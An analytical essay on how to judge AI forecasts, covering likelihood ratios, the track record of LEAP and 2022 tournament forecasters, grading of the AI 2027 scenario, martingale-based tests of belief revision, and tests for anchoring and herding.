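Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.0025. That gap overstates how much the outcome favors the second forecaster, because both thought it was likely. The first gave it 70% and the second 95%, a ratio of only 1.36. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now put about 58% on the second having the better view.

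If AGI does arrive, the evidence favours the first forecaster by six to one, and someone who had 50% trust in that forecaster should raise it to 86%. We therefore learn much more from a surprise than from an uneventful year. If both forecasters kept giving the same chances each year, it would take eight years in a row without AGI for the evidence to reach ten to one in the sceptic's favour.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and domain experts gave 9%. If he doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.09 (0.99/0.91).

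Even a whole season of questions may not show which of two groups forecasts better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935).

### The accuracy record

In October 2026, Todd, a LEAP panellist, compared AI forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months. The table combines this review with LEAP's reports.

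| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by the end of 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (experts) | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
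| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Every quantity had passed its forecast or was close to doing so, usually well ahead of time. Todd's own LEAP forecasts were higher than most but still too low on both benchmarks. Three of Todd's five forecasts were within the stated range, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 with a computer-checked proof, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). LEAP's median expert forecast, a 60% chance by 2040, was in the right direction but much too late. Todd had given a 7% chance by December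 2027.

The LiveCodeBench result is less reliable than it looks because, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the test set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. When the panel answered, the best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 then solved five. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems.

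Checking forecasts early also biases the results. Most of the questions in the table are about the highest value reached by a deadline, so a forecast is clearly too low as soon as AI passes it, but can't be confirmed as too high until the deadline. A review in October 2026 of forecasts for the end of 2026 or 2030 will therefore find underestimates first. Those underestimates are real, but other forecasts, such as Todd's of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026, may still prove too high.

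The 2025 survey avoids this problem because all its questions had reached their deadlines. Its median forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) and on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research (1.1 against an actual 1.13). They were too low on Cybench and OSWorld and too high on SWE-bench. Most respondents followed AI closely, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group wasn't typical of experts in general.

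The 2022 tournament provides the longest record. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which have resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
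| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people expected too much progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about all technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

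Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. Anyone grading an AI forecaster should compare it with both rules.

Accuracy on these questions was not clearly linked to views about the long-term risk of human extinction, so a good score on the first 38 questions is weak evidence that someone's forecasts for 2100 are right.

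### Grading "AI 2027" by its pace

The *AI 2027* scenario needs a different method because it describes one detailed future and gives no probabilities for most of its events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the pace of actual progress with the scenario's. If AI took 16 months to make the progress that the scenario put in its first 12, the pace would be 75% of the scenario's.

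They calculated a pace for each measurable prediction and then averaged the paces. In February 2026 the main result was about 65%. Averaging within categories first gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result.

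By August the estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. The AI Futures Project had also changed what it was grading, so not all of the increase came from faster progress. It dropped older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, left out a Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data, and split one estimate of AI's effect on research into two. Publishing results for both the original and revised lists of predictions would show how much these changes affected the estimate.

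The result affects the group's forecasts. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, Kokotajlo put it in early 2028. The choice of average can therefore move the date by more than half a year.

Critics object that the average hides the most important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research. The scenario depends on that speedup, and in February progress on it was only 17% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the speedup had grown about as fast as they expected but from a lower starting point, because they had since revised down their estimate for early 2025.

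By November, METR's estimates implied that AI was accelerating progress by an amount the scenario did not reach until five months later, according to Lifland and colleagues. The grade had gone from far behind to well ahead in nine months, so it depends heavily on how people estimate the speedup, which nobody can observe directly.

Another objection is that the dates for the scenario's most dramatic claims haven't arrived yet. The scenario describes steady progress until early 2027, and then a sharp acceleration in AI research. Someone who expected steady progress and no acceleration would have made similar predictions for 2025 and much of 2026, so a good grade on those years barely favours one view over the other.

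A pace below 100% isn't a clear failure either. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) note in *AI 2027* that their medians were later than 2027, so they thought events would probably run slower than the scenario.

The authors did record some misses. The scenario had China centralising its AI projects by mid-2026, which they think has not happened. Their biggest numerical error was about public concern over AI. They wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, since AI seems much more prominent than the survey they used suggests. They may be right, but the original measure should still count, because graders who replace a measure after seeing the result can excuse almost any miss.

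### Stale forecasts and selected questions

A frozen forecast can go out of date before anyone reads it. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its panel about METR's time horizon. The longest on record was then 1.5 hours, but on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel's forecasts came out in June. An official who wanted to know what to expect by December would have done better to ask a few panellists again. Freezing works for grading forecasters, but someone making a decision also needs a current forecast.

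Freezing forecasts also preserves mistakes in the question. LEAP had to leave a question about AI use in schools out of its analysis because panellists had read it in opposite ways. On a platform where people keep updating their forecasts, the organisers could have clarified the wording and let everyone answer again.

The choice of questions strongly affects the result. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger logs what it considers the most prominent public predictions. Of the five settled by September 2026, only one, an Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. You would conclude from the ledger that people expect too much of AI, but from LEAP that they expect too little. Both records can be accurate, because bold claims by famous people attract attention partly because they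 are extreme.

The first questions to resolve are also unrepresentative of the full set. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that in ForecastBench, a test that compares AI and human forecasters, the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term ones with plenty of data, while those that need more judgement are still pending. Organisers can reduce the problem by publishing their full list of questions in advance and reporting how many remain open.

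### Many questions, one cause

AI benchmark scores tend to rise together. Epoch AI suggests that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld may reflect the same underlying ability as scores on coding and research tests. A forecaster who underestimates that ability will forecast too low on all of them, so ten misses may come from one mistake.

The number of independent questions that n related ones are worth is approximately

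n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two questions. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, they are worth 1.2.

In the 2022 tournament, experts gave each of the four AI outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, you could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. If all four reflect a single surprise about how quickly language models improved, the evidence is closer to the average ratio, about 2.8 to 1.

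A single event can disrupt many long-range forecasts at once. The PredictionBook analysis points out that the pandemic probably upset many predictions made in 2015 on unrelated topics. A war over Taiwan or a financial crash could do the same to AI forecasts made today.

Graders can average a forecaster's errors on closely related benchmarks and count the result as one question. They can also include outcomes that depend on other things, such as regulation or public opinion. The 2025 survey included some outcomes of this kind. Its median forecast for the share of Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem was 2%, about three times the actual figure, while its revenue forecast was about half the actual figure. One mistaken belief about the speed of AI progress would not easily explain both errors. Across the whole survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform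 people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

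## Whether a path of revisions can show bad reasoning

Forecasts of AGI can't be scored until the outcome is known, which may take decades, but anyone can already see how they have changed. The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, which might look like indecision. Before that, many forecasters had moved their AGI dates earlier for years, which might look like slowness to accept the obvious. Probability theory offers ways to test for both problems before AGI arrives, but these tests need far more data than one forecaster's revisions provide.

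### The martingale property

Suppose a forecaster is waiting for a test result that they think has a 50% chance of being good. They would put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 60% after a good result and 20% after a bad one. Their forecast today should be 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. If they say 30%, they already have a reason to raise their forecast.

Under the martingale property, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold later. This restricts only the average, so a sound forecaster can still make large or frequent changes, or many changes in the same direction.

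*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) used the property to build a test that doesn't require knowing what news the forecaster saw. Augenblick and Rabin defined movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They showed that, for a sound forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

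The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecast changes from p to r, the movement is (r − p)² and the fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − r(1 − r). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

(2p − 1)(p − r).

Before the news arrives, p is known and the average of r is p, so p − r averages zero, and so does the whole expression. The same is true of every later revision, so the sum over all revisions also averages zero. No uncertainty remains once a question resolves, so the expected movement over its whole life is p(1 − p), where p is the opening forecast.

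For example, someone forecasting that two fair coins will both land heads should start at 25%.

| Tosses | Forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, then either | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The path in the last row happens half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75. No path has that movement, even though the forecaster made no mistakes.

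### One path and many paths

Now suppose someone's forecasts go from 50% to 80%, 40% and 90%, and then the event happens. The movement is

0.3² + 0.4² + 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.51,

about twice the fall in uncertainty of 0.25. This could be overreaction, or the news could simply have pointed in different directions.

Augenblick and Rabin proved that if a forecaster starts at 50% on a single question and updates soundly, the movement will exceed 2.69 at most 5% of the time, whatever kind of news arrives. Their simulations suggest that the true 5% limit is closer to 1.31. Exceeding even that would take swings like going from 50% up to 90%, down to 10% and back up to 90%. A movement of 0.51 is well within the limit.

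Too little movement is even harder to prove from one path. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless they make a gaffe before election day. Suppose the chance of winning starts at 50% with 100 days left. Half the time there is no gaffe, and a sound forecast rises by less than a percentage point each day, for a total movement of only about 0.003.

Many paths are more informative than one because luck averages out. If a forecaster followed the path with movement 0.51 on 100 independent questions, the total movement would be 51. The expected total is 25, and Augenblick and Rabin's worst-case formula gives a 95% limit of 50, so a total of 51 would be good evidence of overreaction.

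In practice they recommend a more sensitive test, which checks whether the average gap between movement and the fall in uncertainty differs from zero by more than chance would explain. As a rule of thumb, the test needs a total movement of at least 3. Twelve resolved questions that opened at 50% should provide this on average, but it would take 34 questions that opened at 10%, because they start with less uncertainty to remove.

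Meeting that minimum makes the test valid, but the test may still miss errors. In one set of simulations of forecasters who overreacted moderately, it detected the overreaction in 10% of samples of ten questions, 23% of samples of 30 and 62% of samples of 100.

### What the movement test has found

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to people, an algorithm and a betting market. The people were volunteers in the same geopolitical tournament as the Good Judgment Project. The algorithm, from the baseball statistics website FanGraphs, estimates each team's chance of winning during a game. The betting market was Betfair, a British exchange. Sound updating would produce a 1 in the last column.

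| Forecasts | Events | Probabilities recorded | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,408 people | 291 | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs | 11,753 | 926,083 | 0.93 |
| Betfair | 286,257 | 7,422,530 | 1.05 |

The people's forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. So some people do seem to change their minds too much, and it is possible to identify them from a long enough record.

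Random errors in stated forecasts also create movement, because an accidental rise is usually followed by a fall. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applied the test to AI agents, similarly notes that the same error enters two consecutive changes with opposite signs. To explain the whole 20%, though, these errors would need a standard deviation of 13 points when a person's real belief was 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin thought implausible.

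Betfair's excess movement was smaller, and removing the smallest trades reduced it to about 1%. FanGraphs' forecasts moved slightly too little. One possible reason is that the algorithm relied on games from the previous ten years, and baseball may have changed since then.

The number of revisions alone is weak evidence of whether someone revises too much, because the property fixes the expected total movement but not the number of steps. Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* considers a forecast of whether AI will destroy humanity. If the forecast starts at 50% and changes only in steps of one percentage point, it should take about 0.25 / 0.01² = 2,500 steps to reach certainty, or almost five a week over ten years. With steps of ten points, it would take only 25.

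A commenter called Lawrence replied with a case where no useful evidence arrives before the catastrophe. If the 50% is spread evenly over ten years, the forecast typically changes by only about 0.1 percentage points a week. Both patterns satisfy the martingale property, and the two agreed that forecasters shouldn't aim for a set number of updates.

A good result on the movement test doesn't show that someone forecasts well. A person who starts from a badly mistaken probability and then updates correctly will usually pass. So will someone who ignores most of the news, as long as their forecasts are well calibrated. Opposite errors can also cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, so someone who makes both mistakes could still have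 a ratio of 1.

### Drifting in one direction

Some also suspect that a forecast that keeps moving in the same direction must be wrong, because the forecaster could have made the whole change at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has complained about "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" and wondered whether Metaculus would do better by forecasting its own future forecasts.

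Gregory Lewis replied in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that the direction of a sound revision is often predictable. Only the average change has to be zero, so a likely small fall can balance an unlikely large rise.

Questions with deadlines show this most clearly. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening each month and ten months remain. The forecast should be 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%. After a month in which nothing happens, it should be 1 − 0.95⁹ = 37.0%. The forecaster can say in advance that a fall is 95% likely, but there is also a 5% chance that the event happens and the forecast jumps to 100%. The average is

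0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 37.0% = 40.1%.

There is a 60% chance that the event never happens, in which case the forecast falls every month until it reaches zero. Someone who anticipated this decline by saying 0% at the start would have an expected Brier score of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the honest forecaster, even though the 0% forecast would usually turn out to be right.

Lewis argues that the same pattern appears without a deadline. Before the 2022 French election, a forecaster who gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning should have expected most later news to favour him. In Lewis's example, a good sign raises the forecast to 63% and a bad one lowers it to 54%. These average to 60% if good signs are twice as likely as bad ones, so the forecaster has no reason to start higher, even though the next revision will probably be upward.

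Being ahead of the crowd doesn't prove skill either. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and one forecaster gives each of them 99%. If nine of the events happen, the crowd will have moved towards the forecaster's view nine times out of ten. The forecaster still has the worse Brier score, 0.098 against 0.090, because of the one event that didn't happen. So people who point out that AGI forecasts have moved towards their own early date also need a scored record to show skill.

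Drift is still weak evidence of a problem, since people who react too slowly also drift. Telling the two apart takes a record of many questions, which can show whether forecasters' changes are predictable on average. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, carried out a test of this kind on language models, using forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket as well as other material. A separate model estimated the probability each model expressed at the start and end of its reasoning. The researchers then fitted the line

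change = β₀ + β₁ × starting probability.

For a sound forecaster, β₁ should be zero. If it is 0.1, forecasts that start at 80% rise six points more, on average, than those that start at 20%. The researchers call this entrenchment, because the models become more confident in their initial forecasts. They found it in most of their tests, and models with more entrenchment tended to have worse Brier scores. They could not have detected it from one model's forecasts on one question, because any single increase in confidence might have been justified.

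### Why median dates behave differently

Most headlines about AGI give a median date, and a median date doesn't have to obey the martingale property at all.

Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving each year. The median is then about 6.6 years away, because 0.9 to the power of 6.6 is roughly one half. At the end of 2026, the median date is in the middle of 2033. If 2027 passes without the milestone, the chance in each later year is still 10%, so the median is still 6.6 years away and the date moves to the middle of 2034. The date keeps moving one year later each year until the milestone arrives.

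The possibility of an early arrival only partly offsets this. The median has a 90% chance of moving one year later, and the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, about six years before the old median. The average change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6.1, or about 0.3 years later. A forecaster who reasons perfectly can therefore expect their median to move later on average.

The mean date does have the property. In this example it is about 9.5 years away, in the middle of 2036. A year without the milestone moves the mean one year later, and an arrival in 2027 moves it nine years earlier, so the average change, weighted by probability, is zero. Forecasters rarely publish means, though, because even a small chance that the milestone never arrives makes the mean infinite.

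The movement test requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was, as well as their series of mean dates, as Augenblick and Rabin show. Suppose someone's mean date goes from 2040 to 2030 and back to 2040. The movement is 10² + 10² = 200 squared years. If their original forecast had a standard deviation of 14 years, its variance was about 200 and the swings are unremarkable. If the standard deviation was 3 years, the variance was only 9, and sound updating would produce this much movement at most 4.5% of the time.

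A forecast's variance should shrink on average as evidence arrives. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether its uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive would fall over the next year, the project replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that it could easily rise. If progress looks slower, the remaining probability spreads over more years, partly because growth in computing power and staff is expected to slow later. A wider range after a year of slow progress is therefore compatible with sound reasoning.

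### Carlsmith's argument about AI risk

Joe Carlsmith applied the martingale property to fears about AI in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had noticed that people often became much more worried about an AI catastrophe after trying an impressive new model, even when they had expected models to improve. If they could have predicted that reaction and thought it justified, they should have been more worried already.

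In the essay's example, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their risk estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Their estimate will probably rise by eight points when the model appears, but it may fall by 32.

Carlsmith had in mind the mistake people make when the future model feels too remote to frighten them. The same person might guess that an impressive GPT-6 would raise their estimate only to 20%, which gives 18% today. If they would actually say 50% after using it, today's estimate is too low.

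Carlsmith admitted to a similar mistake. An earlier Carlsmith report had put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. These figures imply a risk of only about 8% if such AI arrives, but Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened when facing it than an 8% risk would warrant.

The property also implies that the chance you give to your probability becoming x times as large should be at most 1/x. If you are at 1% and think there is a 20% chance of reaching 10%, those cases alone contribute 2% to your average future forecast, so you should already be at 2% or more.

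This limit also applies to forecasts of when AI milestones will arrive. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that AGI would arrive by 2030 under its rules. Any of them who would now say 10% on the same question should have considered such a rise at most 10% likely. One such rise doesn't show bad reasoning, but a forecaster who has many on unrelated questions is probably starting too low.

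Carlsmith also suggested that people who think a catastrophe unlikely should generally expect to become less worried over time, because evidence tends to point towards the truth. Commenters objected that it often doesn't. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a sound forecaster becomes steadily less worried until the year it happens. If the outcome depends on a random walk, such as a total that rises or falls with each coin toss, about half the steps lead away from the final answer.

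The essay describes a case in which worry should probably rise. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after a mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. You will probably pass the first mile without seeing a sign, and your risk will then be 10%. Someone who expects AGI soon, and thinks it will probably be safe, may likewise become more worried as it approaches and relax only afterwards. But the increase has to be modest, and going from 8% to 50% would need other evidence.

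Deciding which future beliefs to trust is also difficult. A person who fears flying can predict that they will overestimate the danger once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now. Carlsmith acknowledges this and calls it a matter of judgement, but generally trusts a later self who has seen more. The argument therefore works only for people who expect their later reaction to be better informed, and someone who dismisses AI fears as panic would deny that it will be.

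Frequent swings are also suspicious if they continue long enough. One commenter calculated the chance that a sound forecast would go from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each rise has at most a two-thirds chance and each fall at most a seven-eighths chance, so the whole sequence has a chance of less than half a percent. Even a single question can therefore expose a problem with someone whose estimate follows their mood in this way, provided that the observer chose the two levels in advance.

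### Movement and accuracy on Metaculus

If excessive movement is a sign of poor reasoning, questions with more movement might have less accurate forecasts. An analysis of Metaculus' community predictions, using data from March 2023, found this pattern. Across 1,374 resolved yes-or-no questions, total movement had a correlation of 0.26 with the Brier score, for which higher values are worse. The analyst measured movement only in the second half of each question's open period, to limit the influence of unreliable early forecasts.

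The correlation on 33 AI questions was similar, at 0.28, but could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). Movement in excess of the fall in uncertainty correlated more strongly with inaccuracy on these questions, at 0.36 (p = 0.04). But the analysis included 17 measures, so one result at that level isn't surprising.

One explanation is that updating made the forecasts worse, perhaps because forecasters read biased sources or overreacted to headlines. A simpler explanation is that hard questions cause both the movement and the errors. When surprising facts keep emerging, forecasters have to change their minds often, and they are still wrong more often than on questions where little happens.

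The scoring may also explain part of the correlation. Suppose a forecast stays at 10% and the event doesn't happen. Its Brier score is 0.01. On another question, the forecast is 10% for the first half and 90% for the second, and the event happens. The average score is 0.41 because the early forecasts still count, even though the revision was excellent. Measuring movement later in a question's life reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

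A better test would compare the forecasts just before and just after each large revision. If the later forecasts were no more accurate across hundreds of questions, the revisions would have added nothing. The correlation alone can't show that, and it gives no reason to tell forecasters to update less.

In the same analysis, average movement was about 25% greater than the average fall in uncertainty across all questions, and about 50% greater on AI questions. The analyst couldn't rule out chance in either case. The averages also included questions about dates and quantities, for which movement can't be judged without the forecasters' variance.

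### Testing the revisions of AI dates

These tests can't yet be applied to most published AI timelines. The AI Futures Project's best-known series gives median dates for a milestone that has changed twice. Kokotajlo's reversal between 2025 and 2026 is therefore poor evidence of unsound reasoning, and it is weaker still because it is only one path.

In November 2026, METR's uncertain estimates implied a speedup that the most aggressive forecast from the group's model had given less than a 4% chance. That would count against the forecast if it were the only one, but the model produces many forecasts, and people notice the ones that fail. A fair test would check every dated probability the model produced to see whether events given a 4% chance happened about 4% of the time.

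Lifland's AGI forecast is a better example of one-way drift. Its median moved earlier four times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 in December 2024. A median normally moves later as time passes without AGI, so each of these moves needed enough news or new reasoning to outweigh that. If moves towards earlier and later dates had been equally likely, the chance of four in a row towards earlier dates would be one in sixteen. That is mildly suspicious at most, and Lifland then moved the median later during 2025.

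Many forecasters moved their predictions earlier between 2020 and 2023, but their number adds little evidence of bad reasoning because they were all watching the same events. If language models improved faster than almost anyone had reason to expect, a thousand sound forecasters would have moved in the same direction, and their paths would amount to little more than one observation.

A shared surprise can also last for years. *Learning about the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024) examines forecasts of interest rates and economic growth whose errors looked biased and predictable in hindsight. It shows that sound forecasters would produce the same patterns if they didn't know how the economy worked and had to learn it slowly from the data. AI forecasters face a similar problem, since nobody knows how benchmark progress turns into AGI. Years of revisions in one direction could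 mean that they were slow to respond, or that the correct lesson was hard to learn.

Shared news is less of an obstacle when comparing forecasters. If one person's probabilities move far more than everyone else's on the same questions, the news can't explain the difference by itself. LEAP's repeated questions could eventually support such comparisons because the panel and wording stay the same. So far, LEAP has asked its question about AI's impact by 2040 in only two rounds, so there is only one change per panellist to compare. The AI Impacts surveys can't support these comparisons, because different people answer each time and the property applies to one person's beliefs.

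Metaculus collects a full distribution for its AGI questions, not just a headline date, so researchers could recover the probability that the community gave to AGI by the end of 2030 on each past day. That probability should obey the martingale property, apart from changes in who is forecasting. Researchers could also check how surprising past revisions should have been. For example, if the community's probability of AGI by October 2031 was 10% in early 2022 and 50% a year later, the community should have considered such a rise at most 20% likely. But this evidence would still come from the history of only one question.

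Markets on which company will have the leading AI model are the most promising existing source, because one resolves every month. If the favourite usually starts at 65%, each contract should produce an average movement of 0.23, so 14 contracts would reach the minimum of 3. Researchers would need to exclude very small trades, as Augenblick and Rabin did with Betfair, to avoid mistaking noisy prices for changes in traders' beliefs. The result would show how well traders respond to news about AI companies, though they could do that well and still be wrong about AGI.

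To test the people who forecast AGI, researchers need their probabilities on many smaller events. One reader asked the AI Futures Project for a list of small milestones, each with a named forecaster's prediction and a record of when it happened. The group could choose 100 events each year, such as a benchmark score or a revenue level reached by 31 December, and publish every author's probabilities each quarter without changing how the events are worded.

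The events would have to depend on different things, because benchmark scores tend to rise together. Even with a correlation of just 0.1 between their errors, 100 questions would provide only about as much information as nine independent ones, which is probably too few to distinguish a habit of overreacting from the effects of one unexpected year.

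## Whether anchoring and herding distort AI forecasts

Forecasters can also err by revising their forecasts too little, or by revising them only because other people have. Either could help explain why forecasts of AI benchmark scores have often been too low. When progress speeds up, a forecaster who stays close to last year's number, or to everyone else's, will guess too low.

Anchoring means staying too close to an earlier number when new evidence arrives. Herding means moving towards other people's forecasts for reasons other than the information those forecasts contain, such as a fear of being wrong alone. Deferring to a better-informed forecaster also brings two forecasts closer together, but it is good reasoning.

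Anchoring and herding can produce the same forecast, so we can distinguish them only by later errors. For example, a forecaster might raise their prediction from 40% to 50% on many benchmark questions where the crowd says 70%.

| Habit | Average outcome over many such questions |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Above 50%, because the revision was too small |
| Herding | Below 50%, because the crowd pulled the forecast too far up |
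| Justified deference | About 50% |

Someone who does both may have errors that cancel out, and then neither habit shows.

### Two tests from economics

Economists have studied slow reactions to new information for decades, mostly in forecasts of growth and inflation. In 1987 William Nordhaus proposed checking whether successive revisions are correlated. After a sound forecaster raises a forecast, the next quarter's revision should still be zero on average. Coibion and Gorodnichenko, in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), popularised a related test of whether revisions to the average forecast predict its errors.

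To see how that test works, suppose the old forecast is F₀ and the latest evidence supports a value of x. Forecasters put weight k on the evidence and 1 − k on their old number, so the new forecast is

F₁ = kx + (1 − k)F₀.

The revision, F₁ − F₀, is k(x − F₀). The error that remains, x − F₁, is (1 − k)(x − F₀). Dividing the error by the revision gives

(1 − k)/k.

If the old forecast was 40%, the evidence supports 60% and k is 0.5, the forecast rises to 50%. It has moved ten points and is still ten points too low, so the slope of the remaining error on the revision is 1. If no more news arrives, the next two forecasts are 55% and 57.5%. The revisions are 10, 5 and 2.5 points, each half the size of the one before, so Nordhaus's test gives a slope of 1 − k, or 0.5.

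| Weight on new evidence (k) | Slope in Nordhaus's test | Slope in Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (overreaction) | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |

Luck also makes real outcomes differ from x, so both tests need many forecasts. Nordhaus's test doesn't require outcomes, so researchers could apply it to AGI forecasts now. They would have to use the probability of AGI by a fixed year, because the median date can drift even when the forecasts are sound.

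### Why averages react slowly

Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, applied Nordhaus's test to 188,639 forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries, comparing each three-month revision with the previous one. The forecasters, mostly banks and research institutes, answered every month and could probably see their competitors' forecasts from the month before.

The slope was about 0.40 for the average forecast, so a one-point rise in one quarter was typically followed by another rise of 0.4 points in the next. The slope was only 0.20 for individual forecasters, so averaging caused much of the sluggishness.

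Averaging can make a forecast update too slowly even when nobody has reasoned badly. Suppose a hundred people forecast 40%, the right answer is 60%, and each person then sees a different piece of unreliable evidence. Because the evidence is unreliable, each person sensibly moves their forecast only halfway towards the figure it suggests. The errors in the evidence cancel out, so the evidence points to 60% on average, but the average forecast rises only to 50%. Someone who saw all hundred pieces would have forecast almost 60%.

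A positive slope for an average forecast is therefore poor evidence of anchoring, but readers may still be able to use it to correct the average. If they know that an average usually moves half as far as it should, they can push it further in the same direction. This would be risky with AI forecasts, because if all hundred people read the same METR result, its error doesn't cancel, and pushing the average further would magnify that error.

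An average can also lag because some people haven't updated. If half the crowd moves to 60% and half stays at 40%, the average is again 50%. This explains little of the economists' slowness, since Dovern and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of them revised at least once every three months. It may matter more on public forecasting websites, where many people enter a forecast and don't return to revise it.

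The individual slope of 0.20 is a better sign of a real habit of updating too little. Evidence from the Good Judgment tournament also supports this, since recalculating people's forecasts with somewhat larger updates made them slightly more accurate. But the habit is too modest to explain most of the large misses on AI benchmarks. A forecaster with that slope who raised a number by ten points would eventually raise it by about 12.5 in total.

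One extraordinary episode can also distort the test. The economists' figures leave out forecasts made in December 2008 for growth in 2009. Including them raises the December slope for the average forecast in rich countries above 1, which means that forecasters followed one cut with an even larger one. They may have been slow to accept how bad things were, or the news may have kept getting worse. A few years of unexpectedly fast AI progress would leave the same ambiguity.

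### Experiments on seeing the crowd's forecast

The best evidence on herding comes from Estimize, a website where professionals, students and others forecast companies' earnings per share. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2015) used the site's records to see who had opened the page of other people's forecasts before entering their own. Their sample contained 21,778 forecasts of 1,317 earnings announcements, made between 2012 and 2014.

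People who had looked at the page were individually more accurate, by about 0.3 cents a share. But when the researchers averaged each group's forecasts for each announcement, the average from people who hadn't looked was more accurate 62% of the time.

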